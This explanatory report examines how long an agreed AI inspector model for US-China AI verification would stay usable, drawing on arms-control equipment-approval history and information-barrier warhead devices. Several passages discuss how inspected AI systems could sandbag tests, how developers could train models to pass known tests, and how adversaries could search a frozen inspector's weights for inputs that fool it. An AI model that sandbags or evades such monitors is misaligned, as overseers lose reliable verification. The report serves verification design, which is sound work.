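# How long an agreed AI inspector model stays usable: certification time, frontier growth and recertification

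## What an agreed inspector model is and why its certification goes out of date

An inspector model is an AI model that all parties to an agreement accept for checking one another's AI systems. The idea belongs to verification, the branch of arms control concerned with how one side can know that the other is complying. No such model exists yet, so any schedule for one is an estimate.

Suppose two rival states agree that neither will deploy an AI model above a stated danger level, for instance one that could guide an untrained person through making a pathogen. Each suspects that the other might cheat, but neither will let foreign experts examine its best systems, which hold commercial and military secrets. So they agree on one AI model to act as inspector. When state A finishes a new system, the inspector runs beside it on a sealed computer and puts it through tests that both states had approved.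 State B learns only whether the system passed or failed. The same inspector tests B's systems on the same terms.

Both states will want to test the inspector before they rely on it, and they can only test a version that has stopped changing. Meanwhile, their engineers will keep building stronger systems, so when the inspector starts work it will already be older than the systems it has to assess.

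### Why the inspector might be an AI

Human inspectors remember what they see. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) contrasts them with computer code, which engineers can design to keep and transmit only what the job requires, and which every party can examine down to the byte.

A serious test of an AI system also needs deep access. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that evaluators may have to run repeated experiments on a model and fine-tune it (train it a little further to see what it can be made to do). This requires direct access to its weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. A foreign official with this access could take a copy of the system home. An AI inspector could read the same weights, along with the code and logs, and its operators could wipe its memory afterwards.

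Secrecy matters to the inspecting side too. Harack notes that a test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge, and that a developer who knows the test in detail can train a model to pass it while defeating its purpose.

Harack's argument is about ordinary code, and only part of it applies to a neural network. Two states can confirm that they hold identical weights, but they cannot work out from the weights what the model will do in every case. A careful review might establish this for a short program, but an inspector model needs long testing, and even then some doubt will remain.

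### Three proposals, one of them built

Scher and Thiergart suggest an "Evaluations Bot" that countries would design together and then use on each other's models. It would run in a data centre that both sides trust, and it could probe a system and adapt its tests to the responses rather than only asking a fixed list of questions. Designing the bot jointly would give each country confidence that it is competent and has no hidden mechanism for leaking secrets. They have not built such a bot, and they estimate that AI tools of this general type are one to four years away. They say the whole approach depends on whether such systems can become competent, trustworthy and hard to fool.

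Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) study the sealed computer more closely in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, and call it a Trusted Capable Model Environment. They start with an old puzzle from cryptography, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing how much they have. The two agree on a model, a prompt, what may go in (two whole numbers) and what may come out (the word "first" or the word "second"). If the permitted outputs were "pass" and "fail" instead, the arrangement would be close to the one in the example above.

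For this to work, the model must retain nothing from one use to the next, information must enter and leave only by routes the parties can verify, and the model must be both trustworthy and able to do the task. Shumailov and colleagues imagine an extreme version in which the parties take a chip with an openly published model built into it, X-ray it, compare it with the blueprints, and run it inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals. They report that models can already solve some simple cryptographic problems this way, but they judge that engineers can meet the requirements only in part today. The protection is also weaker than cryptography offers, because it rests on the model's behavior rather than a mathematical proof. They also assume that somebody has already vetted the model, found no known backdoors, and established that it performs acceptably *at the time of deployment*. An inspector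 regime would have to carry out this vetting in full.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, went on to build a working version. They ran three open models of seven to nine billion parameters, small by current standards, inside a trusted execution environment, a protected zone in a processor that outside software can neither read nor alter and that can sign a record of what it ran. They trained the models to resist leaking protected details, and had a fourth model check every answer and rewrite any that gave them away. The models answered questions about a private document, found what several private lists had in common, and searched a private database.

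Without these defences, the models revealed protected details in between about half and all of their answers to hostile prompts. With both defences, the rate fell to 4% or less, but accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions also fell by between 0.6 and 5.3 percentage points.

That is real progress, but it is still some way from an inspector. Duddu and He counted only leaks of details that an automatic detector had already marked as sensitive, so the true rate may be higher. They left out side-channel attacks, in which a spy infers secrets from, for example, the timing of a computation. Every party also has to trust the chip makers, Intel and Nvidia in this set-up, and Beijing seems unlikely to rest a treaty on the word of two American companies. Harack thinks current hardware of this type is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not count on it to withstand a determined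 attempt by the United States or China. Most importantly, none of the three jobs involved inspecting an AI system. A pass-or-fail answer would leave much less room for leaks than free text does, but the model giving it would need far more skill.

Harack describes the one relevant trial with a frontier developer, a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. They showed how organisations can inspect a piece of code together and then run it on private data from more than one of them, though they agreed on code rather than an AI inspector.

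### What the parties would have to certify

Certification is the process by which all parties accept a particular inspector model for use. It includes two checks. Authentication is the inspecting side's check that the equipment reports accurately and that nobody has tampered with it. The host security check is the inspected side's check that the equipment doesn't leak secrets. Arms-control texts use "certification" to mean only the host security check. In the example, B has to authenticate the inspector before it can trust a "pass" from A's data centre, and A has to finish its host security check before it gives the inspector access to its weights. The roles swap when the inspector examines B's systems, so each state needs both checks.

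Neither state is likely to accept the other's word for any of this. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, objects that the classification of Anthropic's Mythos model as a possible catastrophic risk relies mostly on standards that American institutions wrote for American products, and that outsiders can learn little about who carried out the assessment. A certificate issued in Washington alone would meet the same objection in Beijing, and the reverse is presumably true.

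All this testing is worthless if someone can change the model afterwards. Freezing the inspector model means fixing its weights so that the version tested is the version used. To check this, Duddu and He compute a hash of the weights, a short digital fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes, in about a minute per model. But the fingerprint shows only whether two sets of weights are identical. Even slight retraining changes it, and comparing fingerprints can't distinguish a harmless improvement from a planted backdoor. An updated inspector therefore counts as a new model under this check, and the parties would have to decide how much of the old testing to carry over to it.

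### How a frozen model ages

A frozen model does not degrade, so if it could spot a certain kind of dangerous system on the day it was frozen, it can spot the same kind three years later. But the frontier (the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time, public or not) keeps moving.

The capability gap is how far the inspector's ability falls short of the strongest system it must inspect. It grows over two periods. The certification lag runs from freezing to the first permitted use. The service life runs from then until a successor replaces the model. Let *G* be the gap on the day of freezing, and let the frontier advance by a steady amount *g* each month, on whatever scale of ability the parties choose. After *t* months the gap is

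*G* + *g* × *t*

The following calculation uses a certification lag of 18 months and a service life of 12 months, both invented to show the arithmetic.

| Month | Event | Age of the inspector's weights | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The parties freeze the model | 0 months | *G* |
| 9 | Testing is half done | 9 months | *G* + 9*g* |
| 18 | First permitted inspection | 18 months | *G* + 18*g* |
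| 30 | A successor takes over | 30 months | *G* + 30*g* |

On these numbers, 60% of the ageing happens before the inspector examines its first system. Whether that matters depends on the tolerated gap, which is the largest capability gap at which the inspector still meets the error rates that the parties agreed. If the tolerated gap is larger than *G* + 30*g*, the inspector stays usable for its whole term. If it lies between *G* + 18*g* and *G* + 30*g*, the inspector stops meeting those error rates partway through its term, and a "pass" gradually becomes less reliable than the parties think. If it is smaller than *G* + 18*g*, the inspector is already obsolete when its year and a half of certification ends.

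An inspector model probably also ages in a way the formula leaves out, because it stays frozen while adversaries search for its weaknesses. Shumailov and colleagues warn that an adversary who holds an open model can work offline to construct inputs that fool it. Both states in an inspector regime may well hold the weights, since they need them for their own checks, so a state that wanted to cheat could search for such inputs throughout the certification lag and the service life. Proposals to slow AI development would reduce *g* but would not prevent this search.

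### Capable enough, or trustworthy enough

The starting gap *G* is unlikely to be zero because a model capable enough for some task may not be trustworthy enough to be given it, a tension that Scher and Thiergart point to in a brief note on AI verification tools.

The inspector has to be capable enough to find what a well-funded developer has hidden, but the more capable it is, the harder it is to be sure how it will behave. Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility that the systems under inspection could sandbag, or deliberately underperform during a test. There is no obvious reason why an inspector built from similar technology would be exempt. They add that such models would need better resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model break its rules. An inspector that reads a suspect's code and logs will encounter a lot of hostile text.

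Parties who put trust first would probably choose a smaller or older model that researchers have had time to study. Shumailov and colleagues also observe that full verification inside a trusted execution environment in practice restricts users to openly published models, which excludes leading developers' closed systems unless the developers agree to open them. Using a smaller, older or open model makes *G* larger and so widens the gap on the first day of use. Parties who put ability first could start from a frontier model, but they would probably need longer to satisfy themselves about it, which would lengthen the certification lag and also widen the gap.

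Better models will also leave some difficulties in place, because an inspector can apply only the tests that people know how to design. Scher and Thiergart regard the science of AI evaluation as immature, and think many important properties may remain impossible to evaluate even after engineers have solved the security problems.

### Where governments stand

As far as public reporting up to 24 November 2026 shows, no one is negotiating an inspector model. The United States and China have begun talks on AI safety, but these are much more modest in scope.

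The official AI talks between the United States and China are new. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, writes that the two governments last held an official AI dialogue in May 2024, and that Presidents Trump and Xi did not agree to start a new one until May 2026. Its first session was part of a round of trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that, during Xi's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, the two countries agreed to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents and to establish the dialogue, with another round due in November.

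US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since come closest to discussing inspection. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, reports that he said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would help, because states that test in similar ways will find it easier to agree on a common test, but each country would still be examining its own models.

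Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes the Chinese account of the meeting as promising greater cooperation on AI, with no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Public reports mention no separate November round of the AI dialogue. Three days before the summit, however, Washington had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Beijing objected.

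Researchers are further along than their governments. On 24 November, twelve Chinese and Western authors published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper on how the two countries might check each other's AI commitments. They discuss how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check, and sort verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. They also discuss how the two countries could do research on verification tools that both would trust, which is the sort of work a jointly built inspector would need first. The mechanisms vary in maturity, they write, and finding arrangements that both sides can accept will take more research and testing, as well as engagement with public authorities and industry.

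## How long treaty parties took to approve inspection equipment

Nobody has certified an inspector model, but rival states have been approving one another's inspection equipment since the late 1980s. The time those approvals took is a first indication of how long certification might take.

These figures are easy to misread because they can measure two different periods. The formal examination period, when the other side's experts study a device under an agreed procedure, usually lasts days or weeks. The total lead time runs from when somebody recognises the need, or starts work, until the first permitted use, and it can exceed ten years. An inspector model's certification lag would probably fall between the two, because it starts when the model is frozen, after development, but includes all the bargaining and testing around the formal examination.

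### The New START detectors

New START, which capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, entered into force on 5 February 2011, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Inspectors sometimes had to confirm that an object was non-nuclear, as its owner had declared. They used neutron detectors that Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had designed in the late 1980s for an earlier treaty. The detectors eventually became so hard to maintain that the team was phoning retired suppliers for spare parts, and Sandia designed a replacement.

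Russia examined the replacement for 30 days, as the treaty's approval process required, but this was only part of the work. Sandia's engineers built prototypes, asked American inspectors to try them, and ran about 1,000 stress tests. In one, they rolled a detector down a steep hill in its carrying case and checked that it still measured accurately. Sandia says American officials also held "lengthy discussions" with Russia. Inspectors first used the new detectors in Russia shortly before the treaty's limits took full effect in February 2018. Sandia doesn't say when the work started, so the total lead time is unknown, and the table below omits this case.

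START I, signed in 1991, already let the host side examine inspection equipment. The U.S. Department of State's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*, an annex to the treaty, required the inspecting side to deliver one of each item before the first inspection with detectors, for the other side to buy or examine. A host with its own copy can take it apart and look for hidden recorders, which is the hardware version of a host security check.

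Under START I, even a small change of equipment could require diplomatic agreement. The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, the two governments' standing body for the treaty, agreed on equipment lists that gave the make and model of the torches, tool kit and pocket calculators. Replacing a discontinued calculator with a newer one would have required amending the list.

The old detectors lasted for about thirty years because the neutrons they measured have not changed since the 1980s. They took the same measurement under START I and New START as under the earlier treaty, though for a different purpose, and Sandia replaced them only because parts were in short supply. An inspector model has to measure frontier AI, which keeps advancing, so the long service of treaty hardware does not show how long a certified model could stay usable.

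The two governments settled some other equipment questions fairly quickly. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (2010) lists two agreements that their New START commission reached on 21 September 2012, less than 20 months after the treaty entered into force. One was on using tamper-detection equipment, and the other was on acquiring equipment to play back telemetry, the data that a missile transmits in flight. Inspectors may have started using the equipment later.

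### The X-ray machine at Votkinsk

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, including the Soviet SS-20. It allowed the longer-range SS-25, a similar missile assembled at the same plant in Votkinsk. To ensure no SS-20 left the plant disguised as an SS-25, the United States planned to scan departing railcars with CargoScan, a large X-ray machine that measured the length and diameter of a missile's second stage.

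The INF Treaty took effect on 1 June 1988, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter from a history of the inspections. Each side had to enable the other to set up its monitoring system within six months, but the treaty text reproduced by the Federation allowed equipment to arrive later.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, American inspectors at Votkinsk were using simpler equipment (closed-circuit television, traffic gates and infrared profilers) by June 1989, but CargoScan was far from ready. Soviet officials still had to approve its technical documents, and Soviet engineers had to finish its buildings. The Americans then had to ship and test the machine, after which Soviet officials would have to approve both the equipment and the operating procedures.

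The main modules were in place by mid-November 1989. On 21 December the two governments signed a memorandum on inspection procedures that included requirements for CargoScan, and the X-ray unit was installed in January 1990. American experts tested it and declared it ready, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

The Soviet side disagreed. In late February its officials raised concerns about the storage of magnetic tapes, joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant, and the Soviets would not move it into the scanner. The Americans watched it constantly until 9 March, when plant officials took it away unscanned. Two more missile cars followed the same day. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both governments then spent five days at Votkinsk reviewing the procedures,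 and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let CargoScan do what the memorandum allowed. The Federation of American Scientists records that the machine was scanning railcars by the end of March.

The first agreed use of CargoScan came 22 months after the treaty entered into force. Building the machine, shipping it and drafting the memorandum took most of that time, and the argument over the finished machine took the last two or three months. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990) reported "considerable delay" in building and testing the machine. It also reported that the Soviets were worried the machine might photograph more of the missile than it needed to establish the dimensions. A developer would have much the same worry about an AI inspector that could read the developer's model weights.

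This worry may also explain why the television cameras and gates were installed so much sooner. A camera at a factory exit records mostly what a passing guard could see, whereas an X-ray machine shows the inside of the missile. An inspector model with full access to an AI system would be more like the X-ray machine.

The delay did less harm than it might have because, while they waited, inspectors could examine missile canisters from outside and open up to eight a year. The dispute reached the newspapers but still ended within weeks, which was perhaps lucky. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, who include a former INF and START negotiator, warn in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) that public disputes over compliance can harden into fixed positions. They advise governments to take such problems to their joint commissions early and, where possible, in private.

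### Digital cameras under Open Skies

Under the Open Skies Treaty, 34 countries agreed to let one another's unarmed aircraft fly over and photograph their territory. The treaty entered into force in 2002, and over time members wanted to replace film with digital sensors. UNIAN's *US to review compliance of Russia's new digital sensor* quotes an American spokesperson who called film cameras "increasingly obsolete". The spokesperson said Russia could not fly its new sensor on treaty missions until every member agreed that it met the requirements, but could then use it over any member's territory.

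In 2018 Russia presented a new aircraft, the Tu-214ON, with a digital camera. Foreign inspectors first examined the aircraft, its camera and its ground equipment from 21 to 29 May and joined four demonstration flights, according to Shephard Media's *Russia begins Tu-214ON certification* (2018). More than 70 experts from 23 countries took part in the final examination from 2 to 11 September. Twenty-two delegations then signed the certification document, but the American delegation refused. Defense News' *US, Russia remain at impasse over nuclear treaty flights* (2018) quotes a Russian official as saying that the head of the US delegation gave no reasons and cited direct instructions from Washington.

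A technical reason for this is hard to find. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* notes that the members had approved the same camera in 2016 for two other Russian aircraft. All 34 members had also agreed to certify a digital sensor for a smaller Russian plane, the An-30B, according to TASS's *US certifies Russia's new surveillance equipment for Open Skies flights*. Relations within the treaty were already poor, and by mid-September there had been no Open Skies flights that year. Political bargaining seems the most likely explanation, although Washington didn't confirm it. A government could bargain in the same way when an AI inspector model's certificate comes up for renewal.

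The United States reversed its refusal on 19 September, when it announced that it would certify the aircraft (The War Zone, *Russia's New Surveillance Jet To Make First U.S. Visit*, 2019). It signed the certification in Vienna on 24 September (Russian Aviation, *US certifies Russian Tu-214 aircraft for Open Skies Treaty flights*, 2018). The refusal had delayed certification by 13 days. The whole process took just over four months, including 19 days that the inspectors spent with the aircraft. By March 2019 the aircraft had flown a treaty mission over Spain.

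The United States moved to digital cameras more slowly, in large part because of money. Congress attached conditions to the funding for a new imaging system in its defence act for fiscal 2019, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conducts Special Open Skies Flight*. The treaty had been in force for about eighteen years by January 2020, when, according to the Heritage Foundation (2020), the US Air Force was still seeking two new aircraft and digital sensors at a cost of roughly $250 million.

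### A scanner for spent nuclear fuel

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. One of its concerns is that somebody could remove a few fuel pins, the thin rods that hold the uranium, from a used fuel assembly and extract the plutonium. Inspectors can look for missing pins with Passive Gamma Emission Tomography (PGET). The PGET instrument sits underwater around the assembly, detects the fuel's gamma rays, and builds an image of the assembly's cross-section in about five minutes.

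Work on a full prototype of the passive gamma emission tomography instrument began in 2004, and engineers ran four test campaigns between 2009 and 2014, according to Bélanger-Champagne, Peura and colleagues in *Effect of Gamma-Ray Energy on Image Quality in Passive Gamma Emission Tomography*. *A Prototype for Passive Gamma Emission Tomography* (2014) reported that by October 2014 the instrument had detected a single missing pin in two types of fuel, and that the project was due to finish that year. But in 2015 and 2016 engineers replaced the instrument's detectors, electronics and software. They tested it again in Finland and Sweden in early 2017, and the IAEA approved it that December, at least 13 years after work on the prototype began and three years after it had been shown to detect a missing pin.

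The work may have taken longer than 13 years, since there were earlier studies. *Verification of Spent Nuclear Fuel Using Passive Gamma Emission Tomography (PGET)*, by White, Mayorov and colleagues, refers to "several decades" of collaboration with member states.

The IAEA was authorising an instrument for its own inspectors, so this case doesn't show how long a rival state would take to consent. The delay came mainly from technical work, and two of the difficulties that Bélanger-Champagne and colleagues describe could easily arise with an AI inspector. Some detectors performed badly next to real spent fuel, which gives off far more radiation than the sources in most laboratories. The researchers also wanted to detect missing fuel pins, but the two Finnish power plants had hardly any assemblies with pins missing, so the team used the water channels inside intact assemblies as a substitute.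 People testing an inspector model may likewise have few confirmed cases of a developer hiding a dangerous ability, and would have to make artificial ones.

### Twelve years for duct tape

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to chemical plants and weapons sites. The inspectors can use only the kinds of equipment that member states have approved. Member states adopted the first list of approved equipment in May 1997.

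Inspectors soon found things missing from the list of approved equipment. In October 1998 the OPCW's staff used *List of New Inspection Equipment and Revised Specifications for Approved Inspection Equipment* (1998) to request duct tape to seal the gap between gloves and protective suits, a hands-free lamp, and a sun hat, since no approved clothing protected inspectors' heads from the sun. They also asked for permission to use digital cameras, because film from a contaminated area had to be developed afterwards, which added cost and some risk to confidentiality.

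The duct tape, hat and lamp went to the organisation's executive council in April 1999 but did not advance further. In April 2008 a review conference asked for an overhaul of the list and stressed that the members should be able to adjust it promptly as items became obsolete. The staff took scientific advice and submitted a full proposal in March 2010. States sent comments, the staff issued corrections, and the council made its recommendation in October. On 30 November 2010 the members adopted OPCW's *List of Approved Inspection Equipment with Operational Requirements and Technical Specifications* (2010). The new list included a portable fax machine and duct tape, the latter a little over twelve years after the first request. It also included the digital instant camera, for which it cites a council decision of October 2008, ten years after the request.

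The OPCW's documents don't explain why the 1999 request failed. A sun hat poses no technical difficulty and reveals no secrets, so it's reasonable to blame the procedure and the fact that no government was in a hurry.

But the OPCW also made the fastest approvals in this section. Its list of approved equipment describes types rather than particular products, so its staff can buy a new product of an approved type, notify the members, and start using it 30 days later. OPCW's *Invitation to National Authorities of States Parties to Familiarise Themselves* (April 2026) gave notice of an Apple AirTag, a magnifying glass, a shoulder bag and a new head lamp. OPCW's *Invitation* (2025) and an earlier OPCW notice (2023) set the same 30-day interval.

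During those 30 days, members' experts may examine the new items. If the organisation denies a country access to an item, that country can refuse to let inspectors use it on its territory.

Members took twelve years to agree that inspectors could wear a miner's head lamp, but a new model of the lamp now needs a month's notice.

### The cases compared

The middle column of this table is the closest match to an inspector model's certification lag, because it measures time from when the device was finished or fully specified. The column is blank where the sources don't give that date.

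| Equipment | Formal examination | Finished device or specification to approval or use | Total lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CargoScan X-ray machine (INF) | No fixed period; experts' visit of 5 days | 2 to 3 months | 22 months from the treaty's entry into force |
| Television cameras, gates and profilers at Votkinsk (INF) | None recorded | | About 12 months from the treaty's entry into force |
| Tamper-detection and telemetry playback equipment (New START) | None recorded | | Just under 20 months, from entry into force to agreement |
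| Tu-214ON with digital camera (Open Skies) | 19 days in two sessions | Just over 4 months | Unknown, but the camera had approval on other aircraft by 2016 |
| PGET fuel scanner (IAEA) | None recorded | About 3 years, including a redesign | At least 13 years |
| Duct tape, sun hat and miner's lamp (OPCW) | 8 months for the final proposal | 12 years | 12 years |
| Digital instant camera (OPCW) | None recorded | 10 years | 10 years |
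| New product of an approved type (OPCW) | 30 days | 30 days from notice | Unknown, since purchasing dates are not public |

Approval took anywhere from one month to twelve years, so an average would mean very little. In these cases, the formal examination rarely took up most of the time. A negotiator who promised a certified inspector model in 30 days, based on the New START procedure, would be allowing time only for the formal examination, which is the last step.

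The table has only eight rows, and they measure time from different starting events. It also omits equipment that was never approved, which biases it towards successes. The 1998 request to the OPCW included a bar-code reader, a mobile telephone and wet-weather clothing, none of which appears on the 2010 list. It is unclear whether states rejected them or the staff lost interest.

### Which of these delays would also affect software

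An AI inspector model would avoid some of this delay. At Votkinsk, Soviet engineers had to lay foundations, build a railway spur and put up a shielding wall before CargoScan could work. The US Air Force needed aircraft, and Sandia had to custom-build its detectors because no private company could profit from designing and producing fewer than 24 sets. Engineers can copy a model to both capitals in hours, and each side can run thousands of tests at once on its own copies. Some hardware delay would remain because the inspector has to run on a sealed computer, and both sides will want to take one of those computers apart.

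Lack of urgency accounts for another part of the delay, especially at the OPCW. States that know how fast the frontier moves may well act faster than states considering items such as a sun hat. But one party can still hold up approval. The United States regarded CargoScan as critical to its inspections from the beginning, yet it had to wait for the Soviet government, which lost little by the delay. A developer whose newest system is due for inspection might be just as willing to wait.

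Secrecy would affect software at least as much as it affected the CargoScan X-ray machine. The Soviets accepted CargoScan in principle and then argued over where the tapes would go. The equivalent questions for an inspector model would be who keeps its logs, what the logs contain, and when its memory is wiped. The parties can draft answers before the model exists, but the experience at Votkinsk suggests new objections will come up once it is running. The warhead-measuring devices that treaty parties have built with an information barrier are an even closer match to an inspector model. The barrier lets a device measure something secret and show only an agreed answer.

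Rules that require every party's consent would apply unchanged to an AI agreement. Each party would have a veto, including any that joined later. The Open Skies refusal lasted only 13 days, but it shows that one government can, without giving a reason, hold up equipment that all the other delegations present have accepted. The United States and China would also need to create a body to settle such disputes. The INF Treaty, START I and New START each had a joint commission for this, but the two countries have so far only begun a dialogue on AI.

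Technical testing would also remain, and might well be harder for an inspector model than for a neutron detector. The parties can test directly whether a detector still gives the right reading after rolling down a hill. With an inspector model, they would be trying to predict how it will behave when it inspects a system that nobody has built yet.

How the parties define approved equipment could matter more than any of this. START I listed equipment by make and model, so a new calculator required a new agreement. The OPCW lists types of equipment, so a new lamp can be approved in a month. An agreement that certified one exact set of weights would follow START I, and every update would have to be negotiated. The OPCW's method would be much faster, but it depends on being able to describe in a few lines what a head lamp must do and then check that a new one does it. Nobody can yet write such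 a description for an AI inspector, because two models with the same test scores may behave differently on a case the tests left out.

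## Warhead measurement systems built to keep secrets from the inspector

Since the 1990s, nuclear laboratories have been building machines that examine a secret object and report only an answer agreed in advance. The machines are meant to let inspectors confirm that a sealed container holds weapons plutonium without learning how the weapon works. An inspector model would do much the same with a different secret, so these machines are a closer precedent than the X-ray scanner and cameras of earlier treaties. As far as public sources show, none of them has entered routine treaty use, which suggests that an inspector model could also face long delays.

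### From detector to green light

The machines all rely on an information barrier. One well-documented example is the AVNG (Attribute Verification with Neutrons and Gamma Rays), which a Russian nuclear laboratory in Sarov built with support from two American weapons laboratories, according to Elmont, Langner and colleagues.

To take a measurement, the host puts the container inside a large box, where inspectors cannot see it. Detectors record the gamma rays, which depend on the mix of isotopes (forms of an element with different masses) in the plutonium. They also record neutrons, which help show how much plutonium there is. Inspectors never see these readings, because the exact figures could reveal details of the weapon.

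A sealed computer then compares the readings with thresholds that aren't secret. *AVNG system objectives and concept* lists three tests: whether plutonium is present, whether its mass exceeds 2 kilograms, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as in weapons-grade material.

*Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) describes a measurement system that answers each question with a green light for yes or a red light for no. Containers with 3 and 5 kilograms of plutonium would both produce a green light for mass, so the inspectors would learn only that each holds more than 2 kilograms. The system disables itself if anybody opens it during a secret measurement.

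An inspector who sees only a machine's lights can't tell how it produces them, so the designers gave inspectors some ways to test it. *AVNG system demonstration* describes an "open" mode, which displays the full readings when the material is known to be unclassified. The developers also tested the machine on plutonium samples above and below the thresholds (*Reference material manufacture and certification for the AVNG*), a test that a machine that always showed green would fail.

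The designers also limited what the AVNG checks. It came out of the Trilateral Initiative, a programme run by the United States, Russia and the IAEA. Shea recalls in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the parties considered verifying that an object was a warhead, or even a particular model of warhead. This raised far greater security concerns, so they settled for accepting secret items without establishing what they were. Three green lights therefore don't show whether an item is a warhead component or some other piece of plutonium of the right grade and mass. States that design an AI inspector may likewise have to settle for a narrower question than the one they care about.

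### Why both sides want to handle the device last

Either side could check such a device fairly easily if only that side had to trust it. For its host security check, the host wants to open the device, look for hidden recorders and transmitters, and then keep the inspectors away from it. To authenticate the device, the inspectors want to look for anything that could make it show a green light when it should show a red one, and then keep the host away. Neither check is worth much if the other side later has unsupervised access to the device.

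In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) conclude that both parties will insist on the last private inspection, which only one of them can have.

*Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* (Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues, 2001) warns of a "hidden switch", a feature that makes the device give a false answer when it receives a signal or when certain circumstances arise. Tests on known samples would not reveal the switch, because the host would leave it off during the tests. The information barrier makes the switch even harder to detect, because inspectors can't search the raw readings for anything odd. Geelhood and colleagues say that if inspectors can't establish that the machine is credible, it would be cheaper to believe what the host says is in the container.

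The host has the stronger position because the measurement happens in its building and on its material. MacArthur and colleagues note that the host demands total confidence in its security check, whereas the inspectors need only "appropriate" confidence in theirs. They think this imbalance is offset because the roles will reverse at a later inspection and either side can veto the design. They also assume that both parties want the agreement to succeed, but a state that planned to cheat would not.

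The Trilateral Initiative ran into this conflict almost immediately. Mayhew explains that if the IAEA supplied the equipment, the United States and Russia would examine it by undisclosed methods. If they rejected it, they might refuse to say why or to return it. The parties decided that the host country would manufacture the equipment, but this meant the IAEA could not check it in its usual way. Shea (2001), in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, called authentication the agency's most challenging task.

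### Joint design and random selection

MacArthur and colleagues propose a procedure that gives each side most of what it wants:

1. The two sides design the device together, and each receives an identical reference copy.
2. The host carries out its security check on several copies.
3. The inspectors pick one copy at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home. Both sides seal the rest as spares.
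4. The inspectors examine the copies they took home, using any test they like.
5. Both sides test the inspection copy together at the host's site.
6. They use it for the inspection.

The host has privately checked every copy, so it doesn't mind which one the inspectors choose. The inspectors never have the inspection copy to themselves, but the host can't predict which copies they will take apart.

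To see how much protection this gives, suppose the host secretly alters two of ten copies, and the inspectors choose one to use and four to take apart. The chance that they use an altered copy and find nothing wrong with the four they take apart is about 11%, and no other number of altered copies would give the host better odds. The chance that they find an altered copy is two in three. These figures assume that taking a copy apart always exposes the alteration.

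This protection requires ten machines for one inspection, and each side has to guard or seal the copies it relies on. MacArthur and colleagues concede that random selection can become cumbersome and that its practicalities are poorly understood. The joint test is also difficult because the device measures kilograms of plutonium inside the host's building, and it is hard to see how inspectors could put a test sample in it without the host knowing which sample it was. MacArthur and colleagues present the procedure as a proposal and report no full trial.

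Geelhood and colleagues focus on making the device easy to check. They wrote their guidelines at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory for equipment that Russia was to build at a plutonium store in Mayak. They argue that authentication is possible only if all the hardware and software are completely open to examination. Parts should be simple, and engineers should disable any that the device doesn't need. The builders should hand over the source code, the instructions for building it and an explanation of every algorithm. Software should not modify itself, and should run on a minimal operating system or none, because operating systems are generally too complex to authenticate. Inspectors would then compare the device with its documents, apply seals that show tampering, and test duplicates in private.

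This is sensible advice, but turning it into a routine has been slow. Sixteen years after the guidelines, *Authentication and Certification Approach* (Warner, Tanner and colleagues, 2017) described a checklist for both checks, which the team was trying out on a fairly simple handheld detector. They called it an initial step towards a repeatable method.

### Sandia's modules

Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories want to avoid checking a whole new machine each time. *A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification* (Polack, Brubaker and colleagues, 2020) divides a radiation detector into six kinds of self-contained module: a power supply, a detector, electronics that clean up the signal, a unit that sorts the signals into a histogram, a processor and an output display.

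Each module has one simple function, so both sides can feed it a known input and check its output. Data flow in only one direction, which stops the processor from sending hidden commands back to the detector. The processor is the hardest module to trust, so it receives only the finished histogram, with as few bins as possible. One older Sandia device records 1,024 energy channels but uses only 16 in its analysis. The two sides could supply alternating modules, so that each controls what goes into and comes out of the other's parts.

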